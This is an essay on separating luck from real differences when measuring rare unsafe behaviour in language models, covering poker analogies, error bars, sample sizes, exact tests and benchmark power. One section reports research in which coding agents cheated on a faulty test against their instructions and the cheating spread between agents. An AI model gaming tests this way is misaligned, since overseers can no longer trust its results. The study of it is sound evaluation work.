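# Separating skill from luck when measuring rare unsafe AI behavior

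## What counts as luck in a safety test

A safety test of a language model runs the model many times in situations where it might misbehave and counts how often it does. When misbehavior is rare, the count is small and depends heavily on chance, both in which situations the testers drew and in which words the model produced. Separating skill from luck means estimating how often the model would misbehave in the long run and how far chance could have moved the measured rate from that. Much of the thinking comes from poker, where researchers had to decide whether a program was better than a person from a limited number of hands.

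### The Claudico match

From April 24 to May 8, 2015, four professionals played two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em in a Pittsburgh casino against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. In this game, each player holds two cards that the other cannot see and may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Each professional played 20,000 hands, and together they finished 732,713 chips ahead over 80,000 hands. Win rates are usually measured in big blinds; the big blind is a forced opening bet, here 100 chips. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), an account by one of the program's creators, gives the professionals' win rate as 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider a margin of that size huge, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

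Yet the result was significant only at the 90% level, not at the 95% level. A match between equals would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time, even though the organizers used duplicate play, in which two professionals play the same cards from opposite sides of the table.

The two accounts from Claudico's own side describe this result differently. The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called it a "statistical tie", while Ganzfried called it a relatively decisive win for the humans. "Tie" seems the worse description. The two significance levels imply that the data fit a true human edge of about 18 big blinds per 100 hands as well as they fit an edge of about zero, so the result doesn't show that the players were equal. The lead also depended on few hands. Every player started each hand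 with 20,000 chips, so the lead would have disappeared if about 18 of the largest possible pots had gone the other way.

Suppose a laboratory tests two language models on 1,000 situations each. Model A misbehaves 3 times and model B 6 times, so B looks twice as bad. If the models were equally safe, each of the nine failures would be equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. Nine coin tosses split 6 to 3 or more unevenly about half the time, so this result is much weaker evidence of a real difference than the poker professionals' win over Claudico.

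### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose A and B are the same model under two names, and it misbehaves on 0.5% of trials. A *trial* is one complete run of the model on one situation, scored here as failure or no failure. The *failure rate*, here 0.5%, is the probability that the model misbehaves on one trial drawn from a stated distribution of situations. This is the "skill" the test is meant to measure, and the evaluator never sees it directly.

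An *estimator* is a rule that turns test results into an estimate of the failure rate. The obvious rule divides failures by trials, which gives 0.3% for A and 0.6% for B. *Luck* is the part of an observed score that would change if the evaluator tested the same model again with fresh random draws. In this example, luck accounts for the whole difference, and neither score is unusual. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% fails exactly 3 times in 1,000 trials about 14% of the time, and exactly 6 times about 15% of the time.

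*Bias* is the gap between an estimator's average over many repeated tests and the true value. Dividing failures by trials is unbiased because the estimates average 0.5% when the true failure rate is 0.5%. But if whoever reads the transcripts overlooks one failure in five, the average drops to 0.4%, and a million more trials would only bring the estimate closer to 0.4%.

*Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average over repeated tests. Here it equals 0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000, or about 0.000005. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.22 percentage points. A real evaluator does not know the 0.5% and has to use the observed rate instead. The resulting estimate of the standard deviation is the *standard error*, which is 0.17 percentage points for A and 0.24 for B.

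A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a rule that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For A the range runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%, and for B from 0.2% to 1.3%. Both contain 0.5%. (The common shortcut of two standard errors either side would put A's lower end below zero, an early warning that textbook formulas behave badly when failures are few.)

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. If A and B are now different models, with true failure rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, and each gets 1,000 trials, the chance of a result significant at the 95% level is roughly 9% to 17%, depending on the significance test used. The laboratory would therefore miss a true doubling of the failure rate at least five times in six.

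### Where the randomness comes from

If the laboratory had run its test again, several things could have come out differently, and the evaluator can do more about some of them than others.

The first possible source of luck is which prompts are drawn for the test. Whether this counts as luck depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If the evaluator only wants to know about the fixed set, the choice of questions adds no error. The failure rate defined above refers to the wider universe, so here the draw does count as luck.

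Then there are the tokens, the word fragments that the model samples one at a time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the luck of the prompts "data noise" and the luck of the answers "prediction noise", and shows that the two variances add up to the total. For a yes-or-no failure, write $p_x$ for the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$, and $p$ for the average of $p_x$ over all prompts. Then the variance of a single trial on a freshly drawn prompt is

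$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}_x(p_x) + \mathbb{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)],$$

where the first term on the right is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Consider two models that both fail on 0.5% of trials. One has a 0.5% chance of failing on every prompt. The other always fails on one prompt in 200 and never on the rest. With one trial per prompt their scores scatter equally. But if the evaluator reruns the same 1,000 prompts, the second model returns an identical score every time, and the evaluator may conclude that the score contains no luck at all.

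Real tests fall in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that use tools over many steps) ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the formula above, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points if each run sampled new tasks as well as new tokens. Rerunning the same tasks therefore captured only about half of the variance.

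Prediction noise remains even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points in some configurations at this setting. They attribute this to rounding in parallel hardware, the way servers batch requests, and the environment. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

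Refusals show the same instability. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests drew different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) depending on the seed. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, though part of this was noise from the judge. The instability clustered by topic, and for one model 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable while none of those about self-harm were. These models complied far more often than a model that fails 3 times in 1,000, so the percentages do not apply to rare failures, but instability plausibly still clusters on borderline cases.

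Many tests also use a second language model to simulate the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept one customer-service agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. Average success ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across simulators, and repeated runs with the same simulator had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Only the variation between repeated runs is luck in the sense used here. The simulator stays the same when the test is repeated, so any difference between it and real users biases the result. Simulators probably do differ from real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulators more cooperative and less inclined to push back.

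Tools and the surrounding environment also add variation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list slow responses, rate limits, plugin errors, and the rules for retries and timeouts, and note that benchmarks generally don't measure them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) pools all such causes and finds that 53.9% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. The rest came from differences between configurations, which are what an evaluator usually wants to measure.

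The last source of luck is the judge, the person or model that decides whether a trial counts as a failure. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judge models the same transcript and the same policy three times at temperature 0. Pairs of verdicts disagreed between 0.7% and 6.8% of the time, depending on the judge. Even the lower figure implies an inconsistent verdict about once in 300 readings, which is as often as model A fails. Weng and colleagues chose to include many ambiguous transcripts, so judges should disagree with themselves less on ordinary ones. As with simulated users, the choice of judge is a separate issue from how consistent that judge is. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) traced 43.8% of the variance on one safety benchmark to the choice of judge model, and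 adding test items does not reduce that part.

The table sets out what the evaluator can do about each source.

| Source | Can the evaluator fix or replay it? | Does the evaluator know the probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes for a random draw from a list; no for hand-picked prompts |
| Sampled tokens | Partly, since a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output | Yes with access to the model's internals; often only in part through a commercial interface |
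| Simulated user | Largely, if the evaluator runs the user model | Yes with access to that model's token probabilities; no for human users |
| Tools and environment | Yes for mock tools; no for live websites | Yes for faults the evaluator injects at a set rate; no for real outages |
| Judge | Yes, by rereading a saved transcript | Only by estimate, from repeated readings |

The last column matters because subtracting luck requires a baseline. To judge whether a poker player had good cards, an analyst compares the cards dealt with the average over all possible deals, which requires knowing the probabilities. For a deck of cards, these are known. The analyst can also subtract the luck in a player's own random choices if the player can state the odds behind them, which a program can do but a human professional can't. Burch and colleagues based their AIVAT method on this. If an evaluator doesn't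 know a step's probabilities but can replay it, they can estimate the average by repeating the step. If they can't do that either, as can happen with a live website, they can only run more trials.

### A poker hand and a rare failure

Luck is hard to average out in both poker and safety testing because trials take a lot of time or computation. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that a match between humans and a poker program reached a conclusive result over 120,000 hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, write that the program was Libratus and that the match took four professionals 20 days. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested used about 426,000 tokens per run on average.

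Both settings also involve hidden information. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, and a tested model doesn't know what the user will say next or what a tool will return. Both the player and the model also behave partly at random. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes another poker program, notes that the better player may lose a short match because of weak cards or because rare bluffs came at bad moments. Similarly, the score of a model that misbehaves once in 200 trials depends on whether the misbehavior happens to occur during the test.

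Poker hands and safety trials produce very different scores. A poker hand is scored by the chips won or lost, and strong cards tend to go with large wins, so nearly every hand gives an analyst useful information. In the comparison of A and B, 1,991 of the 2,000 trials score zero. A transcript in which the model came within one step of misbehaving gets the same zero as one in which it never came close, so all the test's information about the failure rate comes from the other nine trials. If two of B's failures had occurred in A's trials instead, the ranking would have reversed.

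A yes-or-no trial is not always noisier than a poker hand. Relative to the scatter of single outcomes, the 0.3-point gap between A and B is around five times as large as the professionals' edge over Claudico was. Eighty thousand trials of each model would easily be enough to distinguish A from B, but the laboratory had only 1,000.

Some evaluators instead score severity on a scale from harmless to catastrophic, which makes results somewhat graded, as they are in poker. But the score then measures average severity, which a model can improve while failing just as often.

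## How many trials a rare failure needs

The laboratory that gave models A and B 1,000 trials each could not tell them apart. The number of trials it needed depends on which of three easily confused aims it had: showing that one model's failure rate is below some limit, estimating that rate, or showing that one model fails less often than another. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the requirement for each aim separately for driverless cars. About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. It would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, and 11 billion to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers.

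For a language model, trials take the place of miles:

| Aim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude this rate at 95% confidence, with no failures | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Estimate this rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 9,500 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| Detect a halving from this rate, with 80% power (trials per model) | 4,670 | 47,000 | 471,000 |

### What a clean result rules out

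Suppose a model goes through $n$ independent trials without failing. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from their endoscopic operations, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, it gives a bound of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

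Solving for $n$ gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, rounded up, which is 299 trials for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur (2026) gets the same figures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Other sources give 368 for a rate of 1% because they follow a different convention, using a two-sided interval with a 2.5% chance of error in each tail rather than putting the whole 5% on one side.

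The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A model has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing a test that allows no failures. With 2,995 trials and a limit of 0.1%, a model that fails on 0.05% of trials passes only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its failure rate has to be about 0.0075%, or one-thirteenth of the limit. The evaluator can instead plan a larger test that allows a few failures. *KinyaMed* (2026) does this for a medical system that might label critical cases as routine. Showing a rate below 1% takes 368 cases with no failures. If the true rate is 0.2%, an 80% chance of passing takes 720 cases, with up to two failures allowed. If the true rate is 0.5%,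 it takes 2,470 cases.

Some statisticians object to using the bound as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a bound chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a laboratory checks the same 1,000 transcripts for 20 kinds of misbehavior and finds none. If it uses the upper bound of 0.3% as the rate for each kind and adds the rates, it gets 6%, although the same trials bound their combined rate at 0.3%. A model with 100 clean trials would also look ten times as dangerous as one with 1,000, only because it had fewer trials.

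Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer that the analyst state a prior, meaning a distribution over plausible failure rates before the test, and update it on the result. After a clean result, however, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The uniform and Jeffreys priors, two standard choices that statisticians regard as uninformative, give average failure rates of 0.10% and 0.05% after 1,000 clean trials. The bound still seems preferable for a published result, because readers can check it without agreeing on a prior. Using a prior seems better for a decision that weighs risks against each other.

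### From one trial to many uses

Even with a low bound on the failure rate per trial, a failure can be likely in deployment, where the model runs many times. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is $1-(1-p)^N$. A model that fails on 0.1% of trials has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this conversion to argue that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability of flight software. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. For software that handles ten inputs a second, that is a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, ten copies running continuously would take an average of 114,155 years to produce one failure. Butler and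 Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use and that testers can run quickly, because these need far less testing time. Language models are probably closer to this exception than flight software is, since a laboratory can run thousands of trials in parallel, though the laboratory still has to pay for each trial.

When a task has several steps, the strength of the evidence from failed trials also depends on how much progress the agent loses after a failure in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four milestones. The evaluator starts the agent ten times from a prepared state before each milestone, and the agent fails every time. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this result shows with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole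 task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in deployment than from the prepared states, which the test doesn't check.

### Estimating a rate

When a model does fail during a test, the evaluator usually wants to know the rate itself. The variance of the observed rate is $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives the squared relative error:

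$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{p}\right)^2 = \frac{1-p}{np} \approx \frac{1}{np}.$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the test produces. With three failures, the relative standard error is 58%, and with a hundred it is 10%. For a model that fails once in 100,000 runs, a hundred failures take 10 million runs, which is the figure *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives for this case.

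A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so estimating a rate to within 20% takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96, failures. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles is the distance cars would drive before 96 deaths at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Halving the relative error of an estimate takes four times as many trials, whereas halving the bound from a clean result takes only twice as many.

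### Comparing two models

In a comparison, both scores are noisy. If models with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ each get $n$ independent trials, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n} \approx \frac{p_1+p_2}{n}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time, and power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting $p_1-p_2$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

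$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \quad \text{trials per model.}$$

By this approximation, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,710 trials per model. Keeping the factors $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$ lowers the number to 4,670, which matches Kaur's figure. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 471,000. Detecting that one model fails half as often as the other takes about $47/p_1$ trials per model, roughly sixteen times the $3/p_1$ failure-free trials needed to exclude the higher rate. If A and B really fail on 0.3% and 0.6% of trials, the laboratory needed about 7,800 trials of each.

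Smaller improvements take many more trials to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 7.5 times as many trials as detecting a halving. For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 5% improvement over human drivers would take 215 billion miles, compared with 11 billion for a 20% improvement. Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as a known constant, although Kalra and Paddock point out that it has been falling for decades.

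A test can therefore be large enough for one aim and hopelessly small for another. Five hundred clean trials exclude a failure rate of 1%, but the same number of trials per model would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur accordingly treats certification and power as separate standards. (The formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both the same ones can reduce the number of trials.)

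### When failures are too few for a bell curve

Most error bars use the normal approximation, which treats the scatter of an estimate as a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Having many questions is not enough when failures are rare, because the approximation needs a large number of failures. Kalra and Paddock use it only when they expect more than 30 failures.

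The normal approximation is most obviously wrong when a test finds no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. A model that fails on 0.05% of trials produces no failures in 61% of 1,000-trial tests. The interval misses the true rate in all of those tests, so it contains the true rate at most 39% of the time. The normal interval is hardly better after one failure in 1,000 trials. It runs from −0.1% to 0.3%, while the exact interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

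An exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of failing no more often than observed. Its lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of failing at least as often as observed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that researchers in emergency medicine have recommended exact intervals and the rule of three.

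For comparisons there is Fisher's exact test. The evaluator takes the total number of failures as given and works out how chance alone would have divided them. If two equally safe models with $n$ trials each fail $K$ times in total, the probability that one of them accounts for exactly $k$ of the failures is

$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{2n-K}{n-k}}{\binom{2n}{n}},$$

a formula that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives in a more general form. When failures are rare, this is almost the same as tossing a coin for each failure.

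Suppose one model fails four times in 1,000 trials and another fails in none of its 1,000. The normal approximation gives a p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally safe models) of about 4.5%, which is significant at the 5% level. But the exact test gives about 12.5%, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. Under the exact test, a result with fewer than six failures in total can't be significant, even if one model has all of them. With nine failures, as A and B had between them, the split has to be at least 8 to 1.

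Exact tests err in the other direction. Because failures come in whole numbers, the false-alarm rate usually stays well below the permitted 5%, so the tests miss real differences. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) cites criticism of exact tests on these grounds.

*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) reviews several compromises. Barnard's test, which was the most powerful on average in one large comparison, considers every total number of failures the two models might have produced instead of fixing the total at its observed value. The mid-p version of Fisher's test counts only half the probability of the observed split, so five failures to none gives a p-value of 3.1% instead of 6.3%.

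None of this gives a small test enough power. For A and B, even the normal formula gives only the 17% power mentioned earlier. The sample-size formula also uses the normal approximation, but this causes little error when the aim is to detect a halving of the failure rate, because two models tested at the recommended size should fail about 71 times in total.

### Failures of unequal severity

So far every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that the evaluator wants to estimate the expected harm per trial, and that a model can fail in two ways. It causes a harm of 1 on 1% of trials and a harm of 1,000 on 0.001% of trials. Each kind of failure contributes 0.01 to the expected harm, for a total of 0.02.

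Severe failures account for half of the expected harm but 99.9% of the variance, because the variance depends on the square of severity. Minor failures contribute about 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 to the variance of a single trial, and severe ones contribute 0.00001 × 1,000² = 10.

The severe failure never occurs in about 90% of tests with 10,000 trials. In those tests, the average harm is near 0.01, half the true value, and the estimated standard error is 0.001, while the true standard error is about 0.03. If the severe failure occurs once, the average jumps to around 0.11, more than five times the true value. Estimating the expected harm with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 2.5 million trials, compared with about 10,000 for the plain failure rate.

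The rule of three still applies to the severe failure on its own. If it never occurs in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on its rate is 0.03%. At a harm of 1,000 per failure, that allows an expected harm of up to 0.3 per trial, fifteen times the true total. This bound is wide, but the standard error of 0.001 is wrong. The calculation also needs a maximum severity, because without one, no number of harmless trials can bound the expected harm.

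Reporting a separate rate or bound for each level of severity therefore seems better than reporting a single average. Kalra and Paddock do this for self-driving cars. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars match the human rate takes 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, 3.9 million without a reported injury and 275 million without a death.

### Correlated trials

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials. But evaluators often run the same prompt several times or write many prompts from one template, and these trials tend to pass or fail together.

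Take a cluster of $m$ trials, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, whereas independent trials would give only $m\sigma^2$. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The *effective sample size* $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the trials actually run. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and defines $\rho$ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. For repeated runs of the same prompts, $\rho$ is the data noise divided by the total variance.

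Suppose one prompt in 100 gives a model a 10% chance of failing, and the rest give it none. The failure rate is then 0.1% and $\rho$ is about 0.1. If an evaluator runs 300 prompts ten times each, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 trials have an effective sample size of about 1,600. The evaluator has a 14% chance of seeing no failures, nearly three times the 5% chance with 3,000 independent trials.

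Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for a result with no failures. In the example, doing so gives 20% instead of 14%. The design effect accounts only for variance, but the chance of seeing no failures also depends on other things. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, in which the failure rate varies between clusters.

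Real correlations can be much higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 between questions on the same rule. Accounting for this correlation reduces the effective sample size to around 130 and widens the 95% margin on a score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

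Each additional repeat helps less, because the effective number of trials per prompt can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.258, that limit is fewer than four, even with a thousand repeats. Repeated ratings from a model judge also add less information than independent ratings would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, when a model rated the same items ten times each, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

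Rare failures may also cluster strongly. On one mathematics template, Kim and colleagues traced 82% of a model's errors to a single value in the question. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer new prompts to repeats, and new templates to variations on old ones.

### Agents that influence each other

Agents that work together can also change one another's behavior, which makes them even less like independent trials. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Correct code always failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection.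 An AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Influence is the likely explanation. Agents in the same part of a network might cheat together for other reasons, but in several of Vaid's smaller experiments, groups differed only in what the agents saw.

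Even a modest correlation matters in groups this large. If any two agents in a network had a correlation of 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the design effect would be 26.5, and 256 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. This problem affects one of Vaid's comparisons. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in networks where neighbors were also linked to each other. With 380 independent agents on each side, that gap would be statistically significant. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect it, presumably because the independent units were the networks, and there were only a few.

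The correlation also depends on the model, so an evaluator can't measure it on one model and assume it for another. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The safest unit to count is a whole run that carries nothing over from earlier runs. Kaur applies the same rule to human testers, counting an expert's hundred probes as one trial if each builds on the last.

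Counting each agent as an independent trial can make a failure look much rarer than it is. On the first problem Vaid gave the networks, the share of agents that cheated rose to 30% when the honest ones stayed silent. On the second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. An evaluator who used only the second problem and counted every submission as an independent trial would have reported a failure rate below 0.1%.

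## What published safety evaluations can show at their sample sizes

Many public safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts. Kaur worked out what eight widely used suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, can establish.

### Eight public benchmarks

For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%, and counted how often a one-sided test at the 5% level detected the difference. The table gives this power for four of the suites. It also shows how often a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass with no failures, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate given that result.

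| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance that a model failing on 0.1% passes cleanly | Bound from a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

None of the eight suites has the customary 80% power to distinguish a model that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails on 0.5%, which would take 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test. Half of the suites have enough power to distinguish failure rates of 8% and 4%. Seven of the eight are large enough that observing no failures would rule out a failure rate of 1%.

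Kaur's calculations use only the number of prompts from each suite, assume the failure rates, and treat prompts as independent. The suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, which test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur puts all eight suites on one scale because people cite them to support the same kind of claim, that a model is safe to deploy. The table therefore shows what a test of a given size could detect, but provides little evidence about which benchmark is better.

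A clean result also bounds the failure rate only on prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, so this difference may not be a flaw. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

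### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a test result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose a risky model fails at rate $p$ and an acceptable one at half that rate. For a test of $n$ independent prompts, the ratios after no failures and after one failure are

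$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}, \qquad \Lambda_1 = 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The 2 appears because the risky model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the results shift the odds as follows:

| Failure rate of the risky model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times toward acceptable | 6.8 times toward acceptable |
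| 0.5% | 3.7 times toward acceptable | 1.8 times toward acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times toward acceptable | 1.2 times toward risky |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times toward acceptable | 1.5 times toward risky |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times toward acceptable | 1.9 times toward risky |

Kaur points out that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when a risky model's failure rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. The two are equally strong when a risky model would fail 0.69 times on average during the test, so the threshold rate is lower for larger benchmarks.

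In Kaur's main example, the risky rate is 1%, and a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure (on a logarithmic scale). This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, and zero failures are stronger evidence. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the risky rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur mentions that a failure can count for or against the model depending on the risky rate, but this deserves more prominence, since a reader could easily take the example to mean that a clean benchmark can outweigh a known failure.

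Below the crossing point, a failure is more informative than a clean run. At a risky rate of 0.01%, a clean run on 520 prompts hardly changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles them. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no number of clean trials can disprove that.

The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose deploying a risky model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying an acceptable one, and the two are equally likely at first. A clean result then has to lower the odds that the model is risky by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the risky rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With 100,000 prompts, Kaur's example of a practical limit, a clean result can't halve the odds if the risky rate is below about 0.0014%. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends that laboratories stop asking for larger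 benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A clean run on AdvBench shifts the odds by more than a factor of ten toward a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. That seems right, but a laboratory has to decide which failure rate would be unacceptable before the result means much. A laboratory could also get more evidence from the same prompts by counting borderline responses as failures, which makes failures more common, but it would then be measuring a milder kind of failure.

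### Red-team campaigns

In red teaming, people or programs attack a model and adapt to its answers. As the previous section noted, a campaign in which each attack builds on the last counts as one trial. That doesn't make it weak evidence. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a risky model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after a campaign fails is

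$$\Lambda = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

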